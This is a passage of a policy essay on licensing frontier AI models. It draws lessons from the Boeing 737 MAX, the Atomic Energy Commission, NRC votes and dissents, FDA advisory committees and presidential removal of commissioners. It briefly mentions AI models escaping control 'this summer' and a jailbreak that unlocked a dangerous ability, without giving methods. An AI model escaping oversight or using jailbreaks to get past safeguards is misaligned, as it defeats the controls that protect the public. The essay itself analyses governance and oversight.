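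Congress could pay for the computing power. A licensing law could also make developers hand over the results of every internal test that found a danger, even if no rule required the test. A similar duty on aircraft makers would have covered Boeing's 10-second simulator result.

The authority could also repeat a random sample of the developer's tests. If it repeated one in five, it would have about a 49% chance of catching a developer that had misreported three results and an 89% chance of catching one that had misreported ten. Random repeats would not reveal tests the developer never ran, so the authority would need to design some of its own. If a law relied on private verifiers, officials could test some of the same models and compare the findings, much as the FAA did with Boeing's certificates.

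Staff movement between developers and the authority would be harder to avoid in AI than in aviation because only a few companies employ people who understand frontier models. Banning the authority from hiring them would make it more dependent on the developers' knowledge, and that kind of dependence did far more damage in the MAX case than staff movement did. The authority would lose less expertise if it instead kept new officials from working on their former employers' applications.

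### Whether licensing protects the largest developers

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Critics of AI licensing suspect large developers of the same motive. They often cite Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency, although he also warned about the burden on small companies.

The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. If a review cost the applicant $10 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of that revenue on it, and a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%. Waiting also hurts the start-up more, because a large developer can keep selling its previous model.

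Boeing also had a less obvious advantage over newcomers. Because the FAA treated the MAX as a variation on a 1967 design, it excused Boeing from installing a modern crew-alerting system, which had been common on newly certified aircraft since 1982, accepting that adding one would be impractical and expensive. A newcomer with a new design would have had to meet the current rule. An AI authority that let developers carry approvals over from one model to the next would similarly favor established companies, and might also miss a dangerous new feature, as the FAA did with MCAS.

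The companies' motives are less clear. If a license were mainly a way to exclude rivals, the leading developers should all want one. But in 2026 OpenAI proposed testing without a veto, while Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block models. A company can want a rule for selfish reasons and still be right that the public needs it.

The usual reply is that a law can be limited to the largest developers, as the heaviest duties in the state laws already are. This answers most of the charge, since a small company that adapts an existing model or sells an ordinary chatbot would never need a license. But such a limit leaves the same gap as the FRONTIER Act, which puts lighter duties on a start-up that spends heavily on training but earns little. Basing the duty on a model's abilities and the fee on the company's revenue would close most of that gap. The FDA does something similar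 by waiving the fee for a small company's first application.

Limiting duties by size helps open-weight developers much less, since some of them are large. A license might require the developer to monitor users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model, none of which is possible once the weights are public. Such conditions could amount to a ban on open models, and sellers of closed models would gain customers. There is a real safety reason to treat published weights more strictly, so the commercial benefit does not prove capture. But that reason applies only to models that add a serious danger to what people can already download. An authority that refused open models without showing such a danger would be protecting the closed developers, whatever its officials intended.

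## The Atomic Energy Commission and licensing during an international race

Boeing pressured the FAA from outside the government. A licensing authority can also come under pressure from within the government, especially when officials believe their country is in a race. The longest American example is the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which made material for nuclear weapons from its creation in 1946 until Congress abolished it in 1974. From 1954 it also promoted commercial reactors and decided whether they were safe enough to license.

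### Three jobs in one agency

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a virtual monopoly on nuclear technology, and private companies could not use it commercially. Congress reversed this in 1954, mainly for foreign policy reasons. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, explain that forecasts showed no urgent need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would pull ahead. In 1953 Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would drift toward the Soviet Union if it won. The fear had some basis, since the Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid in June 1954, two months before the new act became law.

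Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the AEC had to go on making weapons, encourage a commercial nuclear industry and protect the public from that industry's hazards. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby said the great danger was that unnecessary regulation would stop the technology before it could develop. Two Democrats in Congress proposed in 1956 that the AEC build six pilot plants itself, because they thought the country was falling behind. The bill narrowly failed, but it put the commissioners under pressure to show results.

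The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) decision on a reactor near Detroit shows how the international race affected licensing. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a complex design that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers concluded that there was too little information to show that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he would attend the groundbreaking on August 8, although the agency had not yet decided on the permit. The commissioners approved it on August 2 by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted in favor, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit with safety questions still open, but he feared that waiting might delay a very important program. Ten years later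 some of the reactor's fuel melted, though without a dangerous release of radioactivity.

The AEC did not approve everything. In 1964 its staff opposed a reactor at Bodega Head in California, close to the San Andreas fault, because nobody could test whether the design would survive if the ground beneath it suddenly shifted by up to three feet. The utility withdrew its application three days after the AEC published this opinion. But Walker and Wellock conclude that officials generally assumed more readily that safety problems would be solved than that companies would build reactors.

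### The accident study that the AEC withheld

In 1957 Congress was considering whether to insure reactor owners against a catastrophe and wanted to know how bad one could be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated this in a study the AEC labeled WASH-740. In their worst case, an accident killed 3,400 people, injured 43,000 and did $7 billion in property damage. They guessed that the chance of such an accident was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year.

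The insurance law was due to expire in 1967, so a congressional committee asked in 1964 for an update of the first Brookhaven study. Brookhaven now assumed a reactor at least five times as large. An early estimate reached 45,000 deaths, and the scientists decided to leave casualties out of their report. They put the damage at $17 billion.

AEC officials hoped that a low probability would offset these figures. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two attempts to calculate that probability. The first could rule out only rates above one major accident per 500 reactor-years. American reactors of all kinds had by then run for about 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe. When no accidents have occurred, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the years of operation, which here gave 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500. The record therefore could not rule out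 two major accidents a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The second attempt relied partly on expert judgment and gave odds so low that, in Wellock's comparison, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had just one accident. The AEC's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless.

The AEC showed drafts to an industry committee, which wanted it to publish no more than a few bland sentences. One commissioner, John Palfrey, at first argued for publishing the study. He pointed out that the AEC was considering reactors in cities, which implied that millions of residents could bear the risk, while telling Congress that the companies could not bear it without federal insurance. In June 1965 the commissioners instead sent Congress a two-page letter that gave no figures and said the damage could be "substantially more" than estimated in 1957. Another commissioner persuaded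 a trade journal not to report on the study. When an opponent of nuclear power asked for a copy, Palfrey himself replied that no new report existed. The antinuclear group WISE International says that the Union of Concerned Scientists forced the study's release in 1973 through a freedom of information request.

Officials withheld the study because they worried that publication would turn the public against nuclear power and help the coal industry, which was campaigning against it. Military secrecy was not the reason, since nothing in the study would have helped anyone build a bomb, and Wellock notes that its existence was no secret. The race with the Soviet Union mattered indirectly. It was a large part of why Congress had made a nuclear industry a national goal, and officials who had to pursue that goal treated bad news about safety as a threat to it.

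### The hearings on emergency cooling

By 1966 the AEC's experts had realized that a melting core in a large reactor might break through the containment building. Public safety then depended on the emergency core cooling system, which floods an overheating reactor with water. The AEC had done little testing of this system and had moved money from that research to breeder reactors, which its chairman called "a priority national goal".

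In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated simulated core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break in the system without reaching the core. The test differed from a real reactor in many ways, so it did not prove that emergency cooling would fail in one. At the time, the AEC was asking President Nixon to support the breeder program, and it tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

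The news got out anyway, and in June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules that required some plants to run at lower power. Public hearings on the rules opened in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half, producing a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. Opponents accused the agency of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position. The final rule made small but important changes. The hearings affected the AEC's reputation much more, because they revealed that its own experts were divided.

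The cooling systems proved better than many critics had feared. At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators then cut it back. The AEC had lost the public's trust by hiding doubts about these systems that open research might have resolved in its favor.

### Reactors that needed no license

The AEC did not have to license its own reactors. Its reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium for weapons, so the agency that wanted the plutonium also judged whether making it was safe. Wellock reports that in 1950 the AEC's safety committee was alarmed that a Hanford reactor could run out of control and explode more violently than experts had thought possible. The committee wanted evidence that the chance was only about one in a million. General Electric, which ran the site, could not calculate the odds, and the reactors kept running.

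Secrecy also allowed worse conduct at Hanford's fuel-processing plants. In December 1949, officials there deliberately released roughly 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine to practice detecting Soviet plutonium production. That was about 400 times the most that could have escaped from Three Mile Island. People living downwind did not learn of the release until 1986. A private company would almost certainly not have gotten permission for it.

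### Why Congress split the AEC

Congressional staff considered a separate safety agency in the 1950s but rejected it, mainly because they thought too few qualified people would take purely regulatory jobs. By the early 1970s, critics were saying that the AEC could not be trusted to regulate an industry it also promoted.

The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) gives the budget figures behind this complaint. In 1969 regulation received $9 million of the $239 million that the AEC devoted to regulating and developing civilian reactors, or less than 4%, and by 1974 its share had risen to 14%. Even then the regulators had one laboratory, worth $1.7 million, while the AEC as a whole had $9.7 billion in technical facilities. The development side of the agency also managed the safety research the regulators relied on. The committee wanted the new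 regulator to have its own researchers, which was the main reason the planned operating budget for regulation more than doubled to $125 million.

The Arab oil embargo of 1973 led President Nixon to support a separate licensing agency, which he hoped would license reactors faster. The AEC's critics hoped it would be stricter. President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and two new agencies began work on January 19, 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Energy Department, took over weapons production and reactor development.

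Congress also let the NRC license the government's own demonstration reactors built with commercial use in mind. The weapons reactors stayed outside the licensing system, and the last one at Hanford ran until 1987.

The split removed the AEC's main reason to favor approval, but it left the NRC with a bias toward refusal. An AI authority could avoid both biases if the law required it to weigh the benefits of a release, as the FDA does with a drug, but gave it no program of its own to promote.

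### The White House task force

The United States has no AI equivalent of the AEC, but since the fall of 2026 one White House body has handled several parts of AI policy. In late September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment, a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

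The Force started work in mid-October and told the companies to report incidents, with the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports. The September accord contained no dates. The companies agreed on some with the Force in early December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

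| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

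These promises are much weaker than a license. They remain voluntary, the auditors have no deadline to finish, and each company writes its own standards. A company could meet every deadline and still release a dangerous model in between. But the Force belongs to the same administration that took Anthropic's models offline in June, so the companies have reason to treat its requests as more than advice.

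### Pressure to approve quickly

Officials now talk about AI much as Murray talked about reactors. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 policy plan *Winning the Race*. In May 2026, Trump cited the American lead over China and other rivals as his reason for postponing the order on reviewing models.

Officials lean toward approval when every release seems to help the country stay ahead. A race can also overload the regulator. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. Utilities still complained about delays, and one executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition.

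The record in AI is mixed. Officials who believed they were in a race still kept the most capable American model offline for 18 days, so concern about an immediate danger can evidently outweigh concern about China, at least for a few weeks.

The race with China is a stronger argument against licensing training than against licensing releases. A developer waiting for a release license can still use its new model internally, including for research on the next one. It loses sales and user feedback while it waits, but the country's technical progress slows only a little. A training license delays the research itself, so officials who fear China have more reason to oppose it. Officials who cite the race should also have to show that a particular release matters to it, because a new consumer chatbot does much less for national power than a model that can find flaws in an enemy's software.

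### Keeping the best systems for the state

Until 1954, the AEC reserved nuclear technology almost entirely for the government. Nobody has nationalized AI, but officials increasingly influence who can use the strongest models, as they did with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what the government could do with a model it already had. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for businesses with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures as probable retaliation for the company's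 public statements, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

Each side had a reasonable argument. The Pentagon thought that elected officials and the law, not suppliers, should decide how the military uses its tools. Anthropic thought that AI was too unreliable to choose targets alone and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. Governments and suppliers often disagree about terms, and a supplier that loses a government contract can usually still sell to everyone else. It could not sell to others if it also needed a license from an authority that listened to the Pentagon. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

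The June executive order creates a similar conflict by letting the NSA's director decide which models the order covers. The NSA protects American networks, but it also breaks into foreign ones. A model that finds software flaws is most useful for breaking into networks when few others have it, because the flaws stay unrepaired. Officials could therefore delay a release that would help defenders everywhere and sincerely call the delay a safety decision.

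The government has a good reason to get access first, since agencies need time to repair their own systems before attackers get the same tools. A law could allow this head start but limit it to a fixed number of days, after which the authority would have to give a safety reason for any further delay.

Licensing could also leave a gap like the one at Hanford, because a license that covers only public releases would not apply to a model that an intelligence agency trained or adapted for itself. Such a model could do damage without going on sale, as other models did in this summer's escapes. Congress could require the same tests for the government's own models and have officials outside the agency that uses them check the results.

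### Deciding in secret

The government took Fable offline without publishing its evidence, and its framework for reviewing models was still secret in October.

Putting the director of national intelligence in charge could make this worse. Intelligence agencies probably know more than any other part of the government about foreign AI programs and how attackers work, but they classify information by habit. The Force has been open in some ways. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force planned to reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as companies, and the White House published the December deadlines. It is too early to tell whether the Force will be as open about a disputed decision.

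Some secrecy is necessary, because a precise description of a jailbreak tells attackers how to use it. But the AEC withheld the WASH-740 update because it would have helped critics. An AI authority could review each document and withhold only what would help an attacker. In Fable's case, it would have kept the wording of the jailbreak secret but published which ability the jailbreak unlocked, whether other public models had the same ability, and what Anthropic had to fix. Anthropic published much of this itself without apparent harm.

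### Developers outside the license

After the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, radioactive iodine levels around Three Mile Island were three times as high as after that plant's own accident, according to Walker and Wellock. The NRC could do nothing about Chernobyl, and an American AI authority would have the same problem with foreign models.

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish models that anyone can download, and the best of these models are only some months behind the American frontier. If the developer with the most favorable view of a release is in China, an American refusal to license it does not remove the unilateralist's curse. An authority could forbid American companies to host an unlicensed Chinese model, but people could still run their own copies.

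The usual reply is that the lead gives defenders time. Suppose an American model is very good at finding software flaws, and an equally good Chinese model will be available for download in six months. The authority delays the general release but lets defenders use the American model at once. If they repair 1% of the remaining serious flaws each day, only about 16% are left when attackers get the Chinese model; at half a percent a day, 41% are left. A delay also makes it harder for foreign developers to copy the American model by training on its answers, which may lengthen the lead slightly.

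Refusing to license a model helps only if somebody uses the delay to prepare defenses. It helps less against biological weapons, because six months is a short time to develop and distribute a vaccine. Once an equivalent model is available for download, continuing to refuse the American one protects almost nobody, and it may even do harm because people will turn to a Chinese model whose safeguards they can remove. A refusal could therefore lapse automatically when a comparable downloadable model appears, unless the authority shows that the American one would still add a serious danger.

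Rivals can also agree on limits during a race. In the 1950s, American, Soviet and British weapons tests spread radioactive fallout far from the test sites and alarmed the public. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the three governments signed a treaty to stop testing in the atmosphere. France and China did not join, and China continued atmospheric tests until 1980, but the treaty ended most of the fallout.

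The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was possible partly because other countries could detect an atmospheric test from far away. It did not ban underground tests, which were harder to detect. Similarly, governments could easily check a promise not to publish the weights of the most dangerous AI models, because a developer that publishes weights wants people to find them. Promises about training or internal use would be much harder to check. China might have its own reasons to agree not to publish such models, since a downloadable model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers Chinese people too.

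A national license would make such an agreement easier to keep, because each government would need some power over releases at home before it could make a credible promise to the other. No statute now clearly lets the US government stop an American company from publishing a model's weights, so it could not guarantee that its own developers would comply. China would have the same difficulty because its filing rule does not cover publishing weights abroad.

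## Commissions, advisory committees and recorded dissent

In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission approved the breeder reactor near Detroit by three votes to one, against the advice of its outside experts. The commission was a single licensing authority, but its members could reach different judgments. An AI authority could also have a commission whose members vote, an advisory committee (outside experts who give public advice that the regulator may reject), and recorded dissent (disagreements that officials write down with their reasons and keep or publish). Regulators have used all three for decades, so there is some evidence about the benefits and drawbacks of each.

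### What a vote adds

Suppose a commission has five members, each of whom judges a release correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is correct whenever at least three of them are right:

P = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four members are right. The commission does as well as the lone regulator in the earlier calculation, who was right 84% of the time, although each of its members is a much poorer judge. A commission of three such members would be right 78% of the time, and one of nine would be right 90%. If members are right less than half the time, the commission does worse than a single member. Five members who are each right 40% of the time are together right only 32% of the time.

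The number of votes needed for approval matters as much as the number of members:

| Who must approve | Harmful models approved | Good models refused |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 30% | 30% |
| Three of five members | 16% | 16% |
| Four of five members | 3% | 47% |
| All five members | 0.2% | 83% |

If one model in twenty is harmful, as before, requiring four votes instead of three makes sense only if the average harmful release does more than about 44 times as much harm as the average good release does good. Requiring all five votes resembles what happened in June 2026, when Anthropic's models could not return until each of several agency heads was satisfied.

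The gain shrinks quickly when members rely on the same evidence. Suppose a developer's evidence misleads the whole commission in 20% of cases, and each member is right 87.5% of the time in the rest. Each member is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 79% of the time, and even a commission of a hundred could not do better than 80%. A commission of any size would have approved the 737 MAX if all its members had depended on Boeing's account of MCAS.

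Shared loyalty reduces a commission's accuracy in a similar way. If three of the five members always vote together, out of loyalty to a party or to the president who appointed them, they decide every vote, and the commission is right 70% of the time, the same as a single member. If only two always vote together, it is right 78% of the time, the same as a commission of three.

### The Vogtle vote

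The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has five members, and it publishes their votes. On February 9, 2012, it approved the Vogtle reactors in Georgia by four votes to one (Scheele, 2012, *NRC issues licenses for Southern's Vogtle project*). The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, cast the dissenting vote.

The commissioners had held a two-day hearing the previous September, with 11 witnesses from the utility and 49 from the NRC's own staff. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* explains that the commissioners ask whether the staff's review was good enough to support a license, rather than reviewing the application afresh. Five commissioners who all start from the same staff report are not independent judges, because they are likely to share its mistakes. Still, they added a license condition requiring a surveillance program for the plant's squib valves, which are opened by a small explosive charge.

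Jaczko's objection concerned Fukushima, where an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011 had cut power to the reactors and damaged their cores. An NRC task force had responded with twelve recommendations for American plants. Jaczko accepted that Vogtle met all the rules in force before the accident, but he wanted the license to require that every safety change resulting from Fukushima be in place before the reactors started. *NRC Approves Vogtle License, Chairman Only Vote for Safety* (Hancock, 2012) quotes him as saying at the vote, "I cannot support issuing this license as if Fukushima had never happened."

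He gave two reasons for distrusting an ordinary promise. The NRC often lets existing plants avoid a new requirement because of cost, unless it considers the requirement necessary for adequate protection, and plant owners had taken decades to address some known problems, including fire protection. He also had a precedent, because after Three Mile Island the NRC had written conditions into new licenses before working out the details.

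The other four replied that nobody could write a meaningful condition about requirements that did not exist yet, and that such a condition would amount "largely to symbolism". They expected to issue orders within weeks that would bind Vogtle anyway. Both sides wanted the changes but disagreed about whether the NRC could be relied on to impose them later.

The majority was mostly right about the near term. The NRC's first Fukushima orders, issued in March 2012, covered the new Vogtle reactors. Later that month it licensed two reactors at the Summer plant in South Carolina, on the condition that they have a strategy for a long loss of power. The condition was a narrower version of what Jaczko had asked for, but his colleagues had already announced the orders, so his dissent may not have caused it. In April he joined them in rejecting a request to suspend the Vogtle decision, according to the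 NRC's voting record.

The dissent added almost no delay because it came out with the decision. It was 13 pages long, and the majority had to answer it in writing, so anyone could see exactly what the disagreement was about. The hearing added more delay. The vote came about four and a half months after it, although part of that time was spent waiting for the amended reactor design, which became final on December 30. The NRC has since adopted a rule giving itself more flexibility in how it conducts these hearings (NRC (2026)).

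A commission can also blur responsibility and cause quarrels. In October 2011 the four other members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission complained to the White House about how its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, ran the agency, and he announced his resignation the following May. The office of Senator Ed Markey, for whom Jaczko had once worked, compiled a list of votes in which the others had overridden him. An outsider could read that list as evidence that the four had reached the same view independently or that they had voted as a bloc.

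### Advice on reactors

In 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission overrode its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Congress responded the next year by establishing the committee in law and requiring it to report publicly on reactor applications. The committee still does this for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

For Vogtle, a subcommittee met four times between June and December 2010, and the full committee reported on January 24, 2011. This work overlapped with the staff's review, so it probably delayed the license by much less than the seven months it took. An AI authority could also run outside review in parallel if the developer gave the committee and the officials access to the model at the same time.

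The committee's report on Vogtle came seven weeks before Fukushima. In October 2011, in a separate review of the task force's proposals, the committee concluded that new information would not remove the need for the most urgent improvements. Jaczko cited that conclusion in his dissent. The committee had not endorsed his license condition, but its public advice let him support his argument with more than his own opinion.

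President Trump's May 2025 order on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told the agency to reduce the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum and to focus the committee's reviews on truly novel or noteworthy issues. This would save time, and a similar rule would make sense for AI because many releases are small improvements on an earlier model. Whether the rule works depends on who decides what is novel. If the developer or the officials handling the application decide, the committee may never learn of an important change, just as the FAA did not learn of the stronger version of MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX.

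### The aducanumab approval

The FDA's best-known clash with its advisers was over aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail. Later data showed that patients on the high dose declined somewhat more slowly in one trial but not in the other.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether it could treat the favorable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. The FDA's statistical reviewer was also unconvinced.

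The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 because the drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and officials judged that this was reasonably likely to slow Alzheimer's disease. They had not asked the FDA's advisory committee to vote on that argument. Three committee members resigned within days, and one of them, Aaron Kesselheim, called the approval probably the worst in recent American history.

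The approval stood, but few patients took the drug. Some large hospitals declined to give it, the European Union's medicines regulator rejected it, and in 2022 Medicare, the US health program for older people, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit.

The approval is a little less clearly wrong than the vote suggests. Two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, later slowed decline modestly in large trials, and advisory committees endorsed both unanimously, so the amyloid argument had some merit. But nobody has shown that aducanumab itself helps patients, it caused brain swelling in many who took the high dose, and the committee's doubts about the evidence were sound.

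The committee failed to change the FDA's decision but probably influenced later decisions by hospitals, insurers and others, who could read its vote and reasons. For an AI model, such influence would protect only people who can decline the product. A bank could heed an advisory committee's warning and avoid a model with poor privacy safeguards. A warning that a model helps people to build weapons would not protect the victims of those weapons, and it may attract customers who want to build them. Advice that officials can ignore is therefore weakest against the dangers that justify a license.

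### How often officials follow advice

The FDA usually agrees with its committees. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross reported in *The Milbank Quarterly* in 2019 that the agency departed from their recommendations about 22% of the time between 2008 and 2015, and that it was more cautious than the committee in about three-quarters of those cases. Aducanumab was thus unusual, because the FDA was less cautious than its committee. Daval and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2023 that, after committee votes on drugs from 2010 to 2021, the FDA approved 97% of the drugs that got a favorable vote and did not approve 67% of those that got an unfavorable one.

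These figures do not measure influence, because the committee and the FDA's staff study the same data and would often agree anyway. FDA officials also choose which drugs go to a committee and write the questions, as the aducanumab case shows. They have been consulting committees less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021.

An AI law could reduce this control by letting the committee choose its own cases and questions, and by requiring the authority to answer in writing before it allows a release the committee opposed. Even so, an official who follows the committee's advice can blame the experts if things go wrong, and the experts can reply that they only advised.

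### Dissent by the staff

The staff who reviewed an application usually know the most about it. At the NRC, an employee who disagrees with a draft can file a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has taken a position, an employee or contractor can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of employees who know the subject examines the opinion, and a senior manager then decides and gives reasons. The dissenter can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

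NRC (2023) sets a target of 135 business days for a decision and another 77 for a ruling on any appeal. The total is about ten months, long enough for newer models to overtake a frontier AI model. Reviews of the NRC's differing views program have criticized its slowness for years. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) collected more than 400 concerns about staff dissent at the NRC. The agency's tracking data confirmed the concerns about delay, but the agency had no process data to check the others.

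A dissent can be upheld too late to affect the decision it opposes, as the Palo Verde plant in Arizona illustrates. One of two emergency diesel generators at a reactor there exploded during a test. According to *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017), the license allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with one generator, and the owner asked to extend this to 21 days and then to 62. The NRC agreed, and staff filed formal dissents. On the agency's current timetable, managers might not uphold a dissent until about four months after the 62 days had run out.

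NRC employees rarely file differing professional opinions. NRC (2014) counted 28 since 2004, among hundreds or thousands of decisions a year. In a staff survey, 15% said they would be unwilling to file one, 18% feared for their careers if they did, and another 46% were unsure. Employees who had filed one were more positive. Seven of the nine who answered a questionnaire said that the process had improved the final decision, and six had received an award. But the NRC sent the questionnaire only to the 12 who still worked there, so it missed anyone who had quit in frustration. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the agency, wrote in 2018 that an internal study of reprisals showed a "chilled" place to work.

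Nobody has counted how many NRC decisions changed because of a formal dissent. Harrison found senior people largely agreed that the agency would keep its dissent programs even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal answer. That is a reasonable justification in a workplace, but a licensing authority would want more from such programs.

The NRC revised its two procedures for staff dissent in March 2026 to make them faster. An official quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) said that staff use them about ten times a year at most, that the agency had been "pretty slow" in resolving cases, and that many of the issues had little to do with safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, had advised matching the effort spent on each issue to its importance. This seems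 right, provided that someone other than the manager whose decision is in dispute judges the importance.

Written dissents are also useful to people outside the agency. In September 2026 Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, senior Democrats on the committees that fund the NRC, were worried about its rapid rewriting of 47 regulations. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they asked for every staff dissent on the changes, every letter from the advisory committee and every commissioner's vote sheet. They could hardly have reviewed 47 regulations themselves, but they could use the dissents to decide which changes to examine.

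For AI, a dissent would have to accompany the decision instead of following it. An authority could give staff two or three days to write an objection, then attach it to the license and publish it without details that would help an attacker. The release would go ahead on time. If the model later caused the kind of harm the dissenter had described, officials would know which safeguard to examine, and Congress would know that someone had warned the authority. Private verifiers should also have the right to dissent, as NRC contractors do, because they would do the testing under several of the bills.

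### Commissioners the president can remove

These safeguards work only if people can disagree without losing their jobs. Until recently, US law let the president remove an NRC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman whose term ran until 2029. He was the first commissioner fired since the NRC began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

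The dismissal e-mail gave no reason. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) quotes a White House spokeswoman as saying that organizations are more effective when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". This may be true of an organization that carries out a plan, but when a body votes on whether something is safe, having several members adds little if they always agree.

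A year later the Supreme Court settled most of the legal question. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on June 29, 2026, it held that Trump could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the people who use it on his behalf so that voters can hold him responsible for what they do. It added that agencies independent of the president often just become more obedient to Congress.

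The ruling concerned only the FTC, but the NRC also writes binding rules and enforces them against companies. National Law Review notes that Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent listed the NRC among the agencies whose protections are now in doubt. On the same day, the Court voted five to four not to let Trump remove a Federal Reserve governor while her case continued. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the majority treated the Federal Reserve as not exercising executive power. An AI licensing authority would almost certainly not qualify for that exception, because granting and refusing licenses clearly involves applying the law to private companies.

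Fixed terms still determine when a seat falls vacant, and the Senate must still confirm each new member. But fixed terms no longer guarantee that a member will keep the seat after an unwelcome vote.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could still require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party, but warns that either could leave an agency slow or unable to act. Suppose a five-member commission is about to refuse a license by three votes to two, and the president wants the model released. With a quorum of three, like the NRC's, he could fire two of the three opponents, and the remaining members would approve the license by two to one. A quorum of four would make approval harder to force, because he could fire only one opponent without losing the quorum, and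 the tied vote would leave the model without a license. But he could then stop every release by firing two members and not replacing them.

There is a fair argument for presidential control, because how much risk the country should accept in return for faster progress is a political question, and voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. But whether a particular model can help an amateur make a pathogen is a factual question that doesn't depend on what the president wants. Congress could therefore leave the decision with officials who answer to the president, and give the factual finding to an advisory committee that reports in public. Members of a purely advisory body are more likely to keep legal protection against dismissal, because the Court did not settle the position of bodies with no executive power. Without that protection, they could be dismissed as easily as commissioners.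 In June 2025 the US health secretary dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines.

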